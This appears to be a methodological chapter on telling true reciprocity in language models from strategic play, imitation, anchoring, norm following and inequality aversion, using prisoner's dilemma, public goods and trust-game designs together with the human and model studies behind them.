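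The researcher first lists some candidate strategies. For each game, they work out what each candidate would have done in every round, given what had actually happened up to that point, and count the mismatches with the player's real choices. If players depart from their strategy with probability ε, a player using strategy k produces a record of T choices with m mismatches with probability

L(k) = (1 − ε)^(T − m) · ε^m.

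The researcher then finds the error rate ε and the shares π_k of the different strategies that make all the records together most likely. This means maximising the sum, over players, of

ln Σ_k π_k · L(k).

In the earlier game, where the partner defects only in round 3, an agent that defects in round 4 and cooperates in the other nine rounds matches tit-for-tat exactly. Its choices differ from always cooperate in one round and from grim trigger in six. With an error rate of 5 percent and equal shares of the three strategies, the probability is about 95 percent for tit-for-tat, about 5 percent for always cooperate, and practically zero for grim trigger. If the partner had never defected and the agent had always cooperated, all three strategies would fit perfectly, and more data of that kind could not separate them.

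Fontana and colleagues applied a version of the method to their three models. Grim trigger fitted Llama 3 best against every random partner. It also fitted Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 best until the partner cooperated in more than about 60 percent of rounds, when always cooperate fitted better. A partner that tosses a coin first defects in round 2 on average, and after that grim trigger and always defect make identical choices, so the evidence for grim trigger over always defect comes from about 2 rounds in 100. The scores need not add up to one, so they should be read as measures of resemblance to each strategy rather than as shares of a population.

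An estimate can only identify strategies on the researcher's list. Han and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. If no rule fitted exactly, a small neural network trained on simulated games picked the closest. Of the 2,277 records labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6 percent matched none of the four rules exactly. Grim trigger wasn't on the list, so a model that played it could only be labelled as another strategy. Han and colleagues therefore describe their labels as resemblances. Longer games make strategies easier to tell apart. So do partners that defect and then return to cooperation, because the candidate strategies most often prescribe different moves against them.

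### What the last round reveals

All the measures so far combine strategic and preference-based reciprocity. The last round of a game of known length can help separate them, because a purely strategic player should defect in that round whatever its partner has done.

Affonso's models differ sharply here. The figures are the percentage of games in which each model cooperated.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
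|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in round 9 but in none of the 61 in round 10, the final round. This strongly suggests that most of its earlier cooperation depended on expected benefits in later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in round 10 as in round 9, so such benefits don't explain its cooperation in the final round. According to Affonso, people fall between the two models, typically cooperating in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds.

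Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Even if they do reason backwards, the 57 percent cooperation rate in the last round doesn't establish reciprocity, because Affonso doesn't break it down by what the partner did in round 9. Claude Opus 4.6 could have kept its usual cooperation rates to the end, which were 92.8 percent after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner defected. It would then have cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds if its partners had cooperated in 59 percent of ninth rounds, which is quite plausible. But a model that cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds regardless of its partner would produce the same figure. Affonso has published the round-by-round data, so anyone could check whether the model's last move depended on its partner's previous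 one.

Gemini's zero is also inconclusive. Both players move at the same time, so an agent that would return cooperation may still defect because it expects its partner to defect in the last round. Letting the agent see its partner's final move before choosing its own would rule out this explanation.

A better experiment would randomise the partner's move in round 9, after eight rounds of tit-for-tat, and tell half the agents that round 10 is the last and the other half that the game will continue. Among agents told that round 10 is the last, the reciprocity index for that round estimates the response that doesn't depend on future rounds. The other group's index minus this one estimates the strategic part. With 200 games for each of the four combinations of move and instruction, each index would have a standard error of at most 0.05.

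Agents that know the game is ending could still return cooperation in round 10 for reasons other than reciprocity. They might be copying the last move they saw, or trying to finish with equal points.

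## Ruling out imitation of the partner's last move

In Pal and colleagues' basic prompt, both players choose between L and R, and the model reads what each chose in the previous round. A model that simply copies its partner's last letter will cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, as tit-for-tat does, without needing to read the payoffs. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) classes tit-for-tat as an unconditional imitation rule. As long as the two players share labels and the payoffs stay the same, no record of play, however long, can distinguish a reciprocator that plays tit-for-tat from a copier.

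Randomising the option labels doesn't rule out imitation if both players share them. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso randomised the labels, but within a game, a label such as J meant the same thing for both players, so copying the partner's label still returned cooperation for cooperation.

### What an agent might be copying

An agent that imitates could be doing any of the following:

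- **Copying the partner's action.** The agent repeats the move, or just its label.
- **Copying a number.** The agent's answer drifts toward a number in the prompt, even one that has nothing to do with the decision. Psychologists call this anchoring.
- **Following a norm.** The agent does what others in its position seem to do, because it takes their behaviour as a sign of what is proper or sensible. Economists call this conformity.
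- **Copying the top earner.** The agent adopts the move of whoever did best.

Game theorists have studied the last kind in detail. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) defines a rule called imitate-if-better, in which a player copies its opponent's last action if the opponent earned more, and otherwise repeats its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, so an imitate-if-better player keeps cooperating. If its partner exploits it, the partner earns 5 points and the player earns 0, so the player switches to defection. After exploiting its partner, or after mutual defection, the player has not earned less than its partner, so it keeps defecting. Grim trigger responds the same way in each case, so a player that seems to hold a grudge may only be copying the action that earned more.

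A capable agent could imitate only to avoid losing, without any wish to return favours. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, proved that in many symmetric two-player games, even a very clever opponent can't get far ahead of a player that imitates the best performer. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can take a 5-point lead by defecting once against a cooperating imitator, but the imitator then defects in every later round, so the lead never grows.

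In a public goods game, the top earner is whoever gave the least, because everyone receives the same amount from the project. To test whether an agent copies the top earner, an experimenter can vary the others' individual contributions while keeping their average constant. Suppose the agent gave 12 tokens last round. In one version, the other three gave 10 each, and in another they gave 0, 10 and 20. An agent that responds to the average will give the same amount in both versions, while one that copies the top earner will give 10 in the first and nothing in the second.

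### Responses that contradict copying

A copier has the same four response probabilities as tit-for-tat, so any reliable departure from them contradicts pure copying. All five models that Pal and colleagues tested depart from at least one of them. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated after mutual defection, where a copier would defect, and GPT-4o defected again after exploiting a cooperative partner, where a copier would cooperate.

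GPT-4o's answers match imitate-if-better exactly, so it may have been copying the top earner. That rule can't explain Claude's answers, because Claude cooperated both after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection.

Changing the payoffs also helps test for copying, because an agent that only repeats letters would ignore them. When Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating in steps, GPT-4o moved from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger. Claude kept the same strategy until the cost of cooperating equalled its benefit to the partner, then switched to tit-for-tat. Claude's answers at that last step are exactly what copying would produce, but the switch shows that it was responding to the payoffs.

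This evidence shows that copying is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much Claude copies. In the basic game, Claude's answers match a copier's after three of the four outcomes, and copying could have contributed to all three.

### Opposite labels, worked through

The simplest way to measure label copying is to give the players opposite labels for their cooperative moves. The agent cooperates by choosing J, and its partner cooperates by choosing F. The payoff section of the prompt might read:

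> If you choose J and the other agent chooses F, you each get 3 points. If you both choose J, you get 0 points and the other agent gets 5. If you both choose F, you get 5 points and the other agent gets 0. If you choose F and the other agent chooses J, you each get 1 point.

The game is still an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what three kinds of agent would choose after each possible outcome.

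| Last round (agent, partner) | What happened | Points (agent, partner) | Tit-for-tat | Copies partner's letter | Copies top earner's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, F | Both cooperated | 3, 3 | J | F | J |
| J, J | Only the agent cooperated | 0, 5 | F | J | J |
| F, F | Only the partner cooperated | 5, 0 | J | F | F |
| F, J | Both defected | 1, 1 | F | J | F |

Tit-for-tat and letter copying now differ in every row. The letter copier defects after its partner cooperates and cooperates after its partner defects, so its reciprocity index falls from 1 to −1. An agent that copies the top earner's letter always ends up repeating its own letter, and its index is zero.

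Opposite labels also remove the shortcut of repeating whichever letter appears more often in the record of the last round. With shared labels, the cooperative letter appears twice after mutual cooperation and the other letter twice after mutual defection, so a model using this shortcut would look reciprocal in those two cases. With opposite labels, each letter appears once after either outcome, so neither is more frequent.

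A real model may reciprocate in some of its decisions and copy in others. Suppose it reciprocates in a share r of its decisions, repeats its partner's letter in a share m, and ignores its partner in the rest. Its index is then r + m with shared labels and r − m with opposite labels, so

r = ½ (shared index + opposite index)

m = ½ (shared index − opposite index).

If a model scores 0.8 with shared labels and 0.4 with opposite ones, r is 0.6 and m is 0.2, so the ordinary experiment would overstate its reciprocity by a third. With 200 calls after each of the partner's moves in each version, the standard errors of r and m are at most about 0.035. The experimenter should set the agent's own last move to J in half the calls and F in the other half, so that any tendency of the agent to repeat that move can't affect the result.

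The main weakness of this design is that opposite labels are harder to follow. A model that loses track of which letter helps whom will answer nearly at random in the opposite-label version, so its index will fall toward zero and the formula will overestimate copying. A third version, in which the partner chooses between P and Q, helps to detect this. The model has no letter to copy, so its index should be close to r, halfway between the other two. If a model scores 0.8 with shared labels, 0.8 with P and Q, and 0 with opposite labels, the opposite labels have probably confused it. The experimenter should also vary the order in which the prompt lists each player's options, because a model could copy the position of the partner's choice instead of its letter.

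The same idea works for a contribution schedule, where the prompt can state how much the other players kept instead of how much they gave. If the other three each kept 6 of their 20 tokens, they each gave 14. An agent that matches their contributions gives 14, and one that copies the number in the prompt gives 6. The formulas above then apply to the slopes of the two schedules, with both slopes measured against what the others gave.

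### Designs for the other kinds of copying

Opposite labels can't rule out every kind of imitation, because a model might work out that its partner "cooperated" and then copy cooperation as a type of behaviour. The table below compares several designs. A plus sign means the agent treats its partner better when the partner has been more helpful, a minus sign means it treats the partner worse, and a zero means no response. In the last two rows, the signs refer to the effect of the irrelevant number or the unrelated player's generosity.

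| Design | Reciprocity | Copying the partner's action | Copying a number | Following a norm | Copying the top earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | + | + | + | + | + |
| Opposite labels or units | + | − | − | + | 0 |
| Help returned in a different form | + | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Copying would harm a helpful partner | + | − | − | + or − | 0 |
| Agent knows the partner's move is random | 0 | + | + | 0 | + |
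| Irrelevant number in the prompt | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated player's choice in the prompt | 0 | 0 | + | + | 0 |

A test can have the agent return help in a different form from the help it received, so that it has no move to repeat. For example, the partner might spend computing time checking the agent's work, and the agent might later give up some of its storage to hold the partner's files. The quantities should be on different scales, since a model that reads "10 minutes" could otherwise copy the number and answer "10 gigabytes".

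An experimenter can distinguish reciprocity from copying with a game in which copying a generous move harms the partner. Suppose the partner can send up to 10 units of water to the agent, which needs it. For each unit sent, the partner loses 1 point and the agent gains 3. The agent can then send up to 10 units through the same pipe to the partner, whose land is already flooded. For each of these units, the agent gains 1 point and the partner loses 3. After receiving 10 units, a reciprocator holds back, while a copier sends 10 and the partner loses 30 points. A selfish agent also sends 10, but would do so even if the partner had sent nothing, so the experimenter has to compare the agent's responses to generous and ungenerous partners.

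In a random-partner test, the agent knows that a die determined its partner's move. A reciprocator has no favour to return, because nobody chose the move, but a copier can still copy it. An agent that dislikes unequal outcomes would also respond to the move, so a response does not prove copying.

Showing the agent an unrelated player's move is the only design in the table that clearly separates norm following from reciprocity. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) examines games in which the two players have different roles, so copying the opponent's moves may not help. The imitator instead copies a "friend" who has the same role in a parallel game. An experimenter could include such a friend's move in the prompt, without the friend's earnings, and vary it independently of the partner's move. A reciprocator should respond only to the partner's move.

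### What irrelevant numbers do to people

In *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, Katuščák and Miklánek used several of these controls with 191 students in Prague. Each student filled in four contribution tables for a game with 10 tokens per player. The tables looked alike, but the number at the head of each row came from a different source in each table.

| Source of the number | Explanations that remain possible | Slope |
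|---|---|---|
| The other three members' own choices | All | 0.495 |
| Choices by three people outside the group, which the experimenters assigned to the other members | Conformity, dislike of inequality, anchoring or confusion | 0.492 |
| Random contributions that a computer assigned to the other members | Dislike of inequality, anchoring or confusion | 0.440 |
| Random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | Anchoring or confusion | 0.322 |

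About two thirds of the slope remained when the number meant nothing. Reciprocity, measured as the difference between the first two rows, was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dislike of inequality accounted for about a quarter of the slope and conformity for about a tenth, though the conformity effect was borderline significant. These shares assume that the effects are additive.

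Students who saw the meaningless number first had an even higher slope, 0.473, which suggests that students weren't simply carrying on as they had with a meaningful table. Katuščák and Miklánek also ran the first and last versions with clearer instructions and new students, 60 in each. The slopes were 0.475 and 0.282. Among students who passed a quiz on the instructions, they were 0.542 and 0.243, so the meaningless number still produced 45 percent of the usual slope.

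The tiny estimate for reciprocity doesn't mean people rarely reciprocate in other games. Katuščák and Miklánek point out that members of a public goods group can't direct a contribution at a particular person. When the other three all give more, they end up better off even if the fourth member gives nothing, so the fourth may feel less obliged to repay them. In a trust game, by contrast, the sender loses money unless the responder returns some.

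Each of the four tables would need only a small change to a language model's prompt, and fresh calls would prevent carry-over between them. Putting the others' average and an irrelevant number in the same prompt would save calls, but it would measure how far the irrelevant number distracts the model. A model could ignore a number clearly labelled "irrelevant" and still copy the others' average. The version with tokens kept is a better test of copying.

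### Cooperating with computers

Another way to remove reciprocity is to replace the partners with computers that gain nothing from a contribution. In *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people playing with computers fell into the same types as people playing with each other, including conditional cooperators who gave more when the computers "gave" more. Participants who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more, and the standard control questions did not guarantee understanding. They concluded that misunderstanding can be mistaken for cooperation.

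*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the test with 845 people, who each filled in the 21-row table once for human partners and once for computers that contributed at random.

| Measure | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution (tokens) | 6.8 | 6.0 |

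Only 7 percent of participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as a consistent reciprocator should. This test was a little strict, because giving a single token in any of the 21 computer rows disqualified a participant. But average contributions, which don't depend on that cut-off, barely differed between people and computers. Laziness doesn't explain the result either, because 58 percent of the 64 people whose tables came pre-filled with zeros replaced them with a conditional pattern for the computers.

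Confusion could also explain why contributions fall in repeated games. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated information about other players' decisions from information about a player's own earnings. They found that the earnings information drove the decline, which suggests players were learning that contributing cost them money.

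Other economists dispute that confusion is the main explanation. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's. This did not significantly change their contribution preferences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training, and found that people then gave significantly more to humans than to computers and divided into types differently. They suggest that social norms explain most of what people still gave to computers.

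Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that the training didn't work as well as it seemed. Wang and colleagues asked participants for their most profitable contribution when the others had given a total of 30, and nearly everyone answered correctly. But in their second experiment, 74 percent wrongly answered Burton-Chellew and colleagues' question of whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give, even after passing the training quiz. According to Strømland and colleagues, some of them may have believed that their own choice could influence the others within the same round.

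Wang and colleagues' participants gave more to computers that contributed more, and an experimenter can measure reciprocity without settling the dispute over why. The slope with computer partners is a baseline, and only the part of the slope with human partners above it can be a response to other people.

### The same result in a language model

If a language model gave as much to computers as to people, it might be confused about the game. A quick way to check would be to ask it Burton-Chellew and colleagues' question about the most profitable contribution. But there are other possible explanations that hardly apply to human subjects.

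The model may treat the people in the prompt as no more real than the computers, and so respond to both alike, even if it would reciprocate towards a real partner. Researchers could make the comparison between people and computers more meaningful by running the other players as live agents whose payoffs depend on the model's answer, and saying so in the prompt.

A "computer player" may also be a less effective control for a model than for a person, because the model could take the phrase to mean another AI agent whose owner collects the points. Katuščák and Miklánek mention a similar doubt about the human experiments, where subjects may not have known who, if anyone, received the computers' earnings. The prompt should specify that a random number generator chose the contributions and that nobody receives the other players' share.

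Finally, the model may recognise a famous experiment and reproduce the rising schedule reported in published studies, regardless of who its partners are. An experimenter can avoid this by removing the partners. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes a method in which people put virtual coins into a "black box" with uncertain returns, unaware that they are playing with each other. In a version for models, which needs no deception, a machine displays a random number from 0 to 20, and the model decides how many of its 20 tokens to insert, knowing that each one returns 0.4 tokens. If the model inserts more when the displayed number is higher, it is responding to the number.

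Once such an agent is deployed, a partner could change how much it contributes just by getting a high or low number into its input.

Copying could explain much of the language-model results described so far. Teo's schedule question gives the others' average in the same units as the answer, so anchoring could account for some of the slope of 0.47 to 0.70 in the largest Qwen model. If it accounted for as much as it did among the Prague students, the remaining slope would be less than 0.25, and dislike of inequality could explain much of that. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt would be the easiest to rerun with opposite labels, because only the payoff lines and the record of the last round would need to change.

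## Ruling out altruism and dislike of inequality

Even a responder that passes every test for copying may return money in a trust game out of altruism or dislike of inequality. Dislike of inequality is especially hard to separate from reciprocity, because the same gift gives the responder a favor to repay and creates a difference in payoffs that it may want to reduce.

Fehr and Gächter's survey counted returned money as evidence of positive reciprocity. Cox (2004) objected in *How to identify trust and reciprocity* that the experiments behind this claim could not support it. His alternative, the triadic design, compares the trust game with two dictator games that have matched payoffs.

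### Three games with matched payoffs

Cox's treatment A was a trust game in which both players started with $10 and the responder could return any part of the tripled gift.

Treatment B is identical except that the responder can't return anything, so the amount senders give measures their generosity.

Treatment C removes the sender's decision instead. Cox gave each pair the same amounts that a pair in treatment A had after the sender's move. If a sender in A had sent $5, the matching pair in C started with $5 and $25, and the richer player could give up to $15. Cox did not tell these students where the amounts came from, because they might then have rewarded their partner for another student's generosity.

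| Treatment | Who decides | Pairs | Average sent | Average returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sender, then responder | 32 | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| B | Sender only | 30 | $3.63 | n/a |
| C | Responder only | 32 | n/a | $2.06 |

Senders gave $2.34 more when the responder could return money, which Cox attributes to trust. Responders gave $2.88 more when the sender had chosen to send the money, which he attributes to reciprocity. That $2.88 is 58 percent of what responders returned in the trust game, and they would apparently have given the rest anyway.

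The evidence is stronger for trust than for reciprocity. All three of Cox's tests of the difference in amounts sent gave a p-value of 0.010. For the difference in amounts returned, a one-sided t-test gave 0.018, a rank-based test gave 0.061, and a test comparing whole distributions gave 0.219. Cox's reported standard deviations imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about $0.20 to $5.60 for the difference in amounts returned.

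The difference in returns was also clearest after large gifts. When the sender had given all $10, five of the 13 responders returned at least $10, compared with one of the 13 responders with the same holdings in treatment C. After gifts of $4 or less, some students in treatment C gave more than their counterparts in the trust game.

Two attempts to repeat the experiment online reproduced the result for trust but not for reciprocity. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020) used workers from Amazon's online job marketplace. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) used Americans on the survey platform Prolific, and its responders did not give significantly less when the sender had made no decision.

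Small samples could produce such a failure even if people do reciprocate. With as much variation as Cox found, an experiment needs about 55 responders in each treatment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $2.88. Even so, after two failures and a borderline original result, it is uncertain how much people reciprocate in this game, so it is also uncertain what a language model's score should be compared with.

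### A worked example

Suppose a sender sends 5 of its 10 tokens. It now has 5, and the responder has 25. The responder returns 9, which leaves the sender with 14 and the responder with 16.

In a separate game, the same responder starts with 25 tokens and its partner with 5. Nobody has sent anything, and the responder can again give up to 15. This time it gives 5, which is its dictator baseline for these holdings. The other 4 tokens it gave in the earlier game are therefore attributable to reciprocity.

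| Responder | Gives after the gift | Gives from the same holdings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Evens out the totals | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The responder above | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The inference works because the available outcomes are the same in both games. The responder could have given 9 in the second game but gave 5, so a fixed preference over outcomes can't explain why it gave 9 after the gift. Tokens come in whole numbers, and an agent might be indifferent between two neighbouring amounts, so Cox's strict criterion for a single responder requires the amounts given in the two games to differ by more than 1.

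An ordinary dictator game is the wrong baseline. If both players started with 10 tokens, the responder that evens out totals would give nothing. Subtracting that zero from the 10 tokens it returned in the trust game would wrongly attribute all 10 to reciprocity.

### Writing the motives as a formula

In 2002, Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, proposed a utility function that covers several of these motives. If the agent ends with x tokens and its partner with y, the agent's utility is

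U = (1 − w)·x + w·y, where w = ρ·r + σ·s + θ·q.

Here w is the weight that the agent puts on its partner's tokens. r is 1 when the agent is ahead and 0 otherwise, s is 1 when it is behind and 0 otherwise, and q is −1 if the partner has misbehaved and 0 otherwise. ρ is the weight when the agent is ahead, σ is the weight when it is behind, and θ is how much the weight falls after misbehaviour.

Each of the three needs its own comparison. In the choices below, the agent's tokens come first.

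| Choice | What happened before | Agent prefers the second option if |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) or (9, 5) | Nothing | ρ > 1/4 |
| (4, 8) or (3, 12) | Nothing | σ > 1/5 |
| (10, 2) or (9, 5) | Partner misbehaved | ρ − θ > 1/4 |

A single choice shows only which side of the threshold the agent is on, so the experimenter has to vary the payoffs until the agent switches. Repeating the same choices with and without misbehaviour shows how far the switching point moves, which identifies θ.

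Choices are harder to interpret when one option leaves the chooser with more than the recipient and the other leaves it with less. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) describes one from Charness and Rabin's experiment, which the economist John Horton adapted for GPT-3.5. The chooser can take 600 and leave the recipient 300, or take 500 and leave the recipient 700. The formula gives utilities of 600 − 300ρ and 500 + 200σ, so the agent takes the smaller sum if 3ρ + 2σ is greater than 1. Many combinations of ρ and σ satisfy that condition.

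Language models also choose inconsistently, so they rarely switch from one option to the other at a single clear point. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by estimating a model's altruism and inequality weights together with how precisely it follows them and how often it lapses. The model chooses among allocations that include some giving it more than the other party and some giving it less, which provide information about its weights in both cases.

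The formula also shows how the triadic design can miss reciprocity. Returning a token takes 1 from the responder and gives 1 to the sender, so a responder who is ahead prefers to return it only if w is above one half. Suppose a responder's w is 0.2 in the control and the sender's kindness raises it to 0.4. The responder still gives nothing in either game. If the experimenter tripled the amount the responder gives in both games, the threshold would fall to one quarter, and the responder would give after the sender's kindness but not in the control.

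Charness and Rabin's θ covers only responses to misbehaviour. They found that people stop being willing to sacrifice for a partner who will not sacrifice, and sometimes punish unfairness. Representing gratitude requires another term that raises w after a helpful act. Comparing treatments A and C identifies that term. Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj later extended the triadic design to the moonlighting game, in which the first mover can provoke either gratitude or punishment.

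### Outcomes and intentions

The best-known model of dislike of inequality comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. In their model, the agent's utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

The agent loses α for each token by which it is behind and β for each token by which it is ahead. When it is ahead, the formula reduces to (1 − β)·x + β·y, which is Charness and Rabin's formula with ρ equal to β. When it is behind, σ equals −α. The model has no counterpart to θ, because only the final amounts matter. Such an agent would give the same amount in treatments A and C whatever its α and β, so a reliable difference between the two is evidence against the model.

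*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) summarises work by Leng and Yuan in which GPT-4 was charitable when it had more than its partner and envious when it had less. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, both α and β were positive. A model with a large enough β, which measures dislike of having more than one's partner, would return money in every trust game without reciprocating.

In other theories, an agent's preferences depend on what it believes its partner intended. Matthew Rabin proposed one in 1993 for games in which players move at the same time, and Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the approach to sequential games, such as the trust game. In these models, an act is kind if the partner meant the agent to get more than a fair reference amount. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger set this amount at the midpoint between the most and the least the partner could have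 meant the agent to get. An agent that believes its partner was kind gains utility from being kind in return.

The partner's expectations therefore matter. Suppose a sender with 10 tokens can send either 0 or 5, and sending 0 leaves the responder with 10.

- If the sender sends 5 and expects nothing back, it means the responder to end up with 25. The midpoint of 10 and 25 is 17.5, so the kindness of the act is 7.5.
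- If the sender sends 5 and expects 9 back, it means the responder to end up with 16. The midpoint of 10 and 16 is 13, so the kindness is only 3.

The responder receives the same 15 tokens in both cases, but the gift is less than half as kind if the responder believes the sender expected a return. An experimenter can test whether this belief affects the responder by asking live senders what they expect and telling the responder. An agent that cares only about outcomes would ignore the information. If the sender had no choice, the most and the least it could have given are equal, so its kindness is zero.

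### When chance or an outsider makes the decision

Treatment C removes the sender's choice, but it also changes where the responder's extra money comes from. In the trust game, that money began as the sender's, and the responder may feel that the sender still has a claim on it. In treatment C, it came from the experimenter. A referee of Cox's paper similarly objected that the three treatments might bring different norms of fairness to mind. If so, people would be applying different rules of thumb, and the difference between treatments would not measure a change in one set of preferences. Cox left this to later research. Brülhart and Usunier, in *Verified Trust, Reciprocity, Altruism and Noise in Trust Games*, also warn that differences in protocol and framing can bias such tests.

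A closer control keeps the transaction the same and changes only who decides. Gary Charness did this in an experiment published in 2004, using controls that Sally Blount had devised for ultimatum offers. In his gift exchange game, an employer pays a wage, and a worker then makes a contribution that costs the worker and benefits the employer. The employer chose the wage in some sessions, while a random draw or an outside party set it in others.

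Cox reports that workers contributed somewhat more on average when the wage was set at random or by an outside party than when the employer chose it. This was because workers contributed less after a low wage if the employer had chosen it, which is consistent with negative reciprocity. The averages provide no sign that workers gave extra to employers who had chosen to be generous. If workers were mainly repaying generosity, they should have contributed most when the employer chose the wage.

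Another control, by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (1998), has the first player choose between two options with identical payoffs, so the choice can't be kind or unkind. Cox reports that they found no significant difference between responses to these choices and responses to choices between different payoffs.

The same idea can separate gratitude from entitlement in a trust game. In another version, a die decides how many of the sender's tokens go to the responder. The tokens still come from the sender and still triple, but the sender has done nothing kind. If the responder in the earlier example gives 6 tokens in this version, 3 tokens of the difference between its earlier returns of 9 and 5 would be a response to the sender's choice, and the remaining 1 would reflect where the tokens came from.

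### Running the design with a language model

For a language model, the trust-game prompt might read:

> You and another participant each started with 10 tokens. The other participant could send you any number of its tokens, and each one would become 3. It chose to send 5. You now have 25 tokens and it has 5. You can give it from 0 to 15 of your tokens. This happens once, and you will not meet again. How many do you give?

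In the chance version, the middle of the prompt would say that a random draw could move any number of the other participant's tokens, and that it moved 5. The control corresponding to treatment C would leave out the history and begin with "You have 25 tokens and another participant has 5." The rest of the prompt would be the same in all three versions.

Small differences in wording could ruin the comparison. If the trust-game prompt used the verb "return" and the control used "give", the verb alone might change the answer. The upper limit must also match, because a model that tends to choose half of the maximum would give 7 or 8 tokens with a limit of 15 and 12 or 13 with a limit of 25. The partner's holding of 5 appears in every version, so a model that copies this number will do so in all of them. The trust-game and chance versions also both state that 5 tokens moved, so comparing those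 two controls better for anchoring.

Each call should start in a fresh context, so that the same model can play every version with no record of the others. Cox had to compare different people because a student who had played one version would have remembered it in the next.

If answers have a standard deviation of 4 tokens, the experimenter needs about 250 calls per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1 token. Some models will need more calls. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as senders mostly invested nothing, everything or a simple fraction such as half. If a responder gives 0 tokens on half its runs and 10 on the rest, the standard deviation is 5 and the experimenter needs about 390 calls per version. The experimenter should also test several gift sizes, since the differences in Cox's data appeared mainly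 after large gifts.

The design assumes that an agent has the same preferences in every version, which is doubtful for language models. Xie et al. (2024) ran several games with chatbots, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and report that the payoff preferences they inferred could be inconsistent from one game to another. The chance version makes this less of a problem, because its prompt describes almost the same game as the trust game.

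### What trust-game studies of models have measured

Most of this research concerns senders. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 53 different personas and had them play both the trust game and a dictator game like Cox's treatment B. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average when its partner could return money and $6.30 when the partner could not, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The smaller Llama2-13b showed no tendency to send more when its partner could return money.

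In Xie and colleagues' study, the possibility of a return accounted for only 9 percent of what GPT-4 sent, compared with 39 percent for Cox's students, who supplied the human figures. GPT-4's sending therefore looks mostly like generosity, although Xie and colleagues conclude that it anticipates reciprocity as people do. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. Cox gave both players $10, while Xie and colleagues describe giving $10 only to the sender, which makes the partner a more appealing recipient.

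*Social Priors* (2026) also includes the sender's dictator game. It compares an original model with fine-tuned "prosocial" and "antisocial" versions. The prosocial models sent more than the antisocial ones to strangers who use AI assistants, but they also gave such users more on average in the dictator game, so some of the extra sending may be generosity. After three exchanges in which the partner had exploited the sender, the prosocial models sent nothing, but after ten such exchanges they sent $4.30. Neither growing distrust nor a wish to retaliate would explain this increase.

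Without the dictator comparison, the amount sent could reflect trust, generosity, or both. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports trust indices from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models, but a decline in generosity could also make them send less.

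Studies of responders have a similar gap. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard. It suggests that even models told to be selfish showed some reciprocity that strategy alone does not explain. But it used a dictator game only to sort its human participants, so the amounts the models returned could reflect generosity or dislike of inequality. The models also played many games in each chat, so their earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

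*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) asks models how they would respond as second movers in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, both after cooperation and after defection. This shows whether their behaviour is conditional. But the two situations offer different payoffs. With the usual payoffs, a second mover who wants equal outcomes would cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, as a reciprocator would.

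*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) compares 20 models' assumptions about how much responders return in trust games with a meta-analysis of human games. These assumptions helped predict GPT-4.1's decisions after it had seen a single earlier interaction. A model could return the usual amount because it expects responders to do so, which is closer to following a norm than to repaying a favour.

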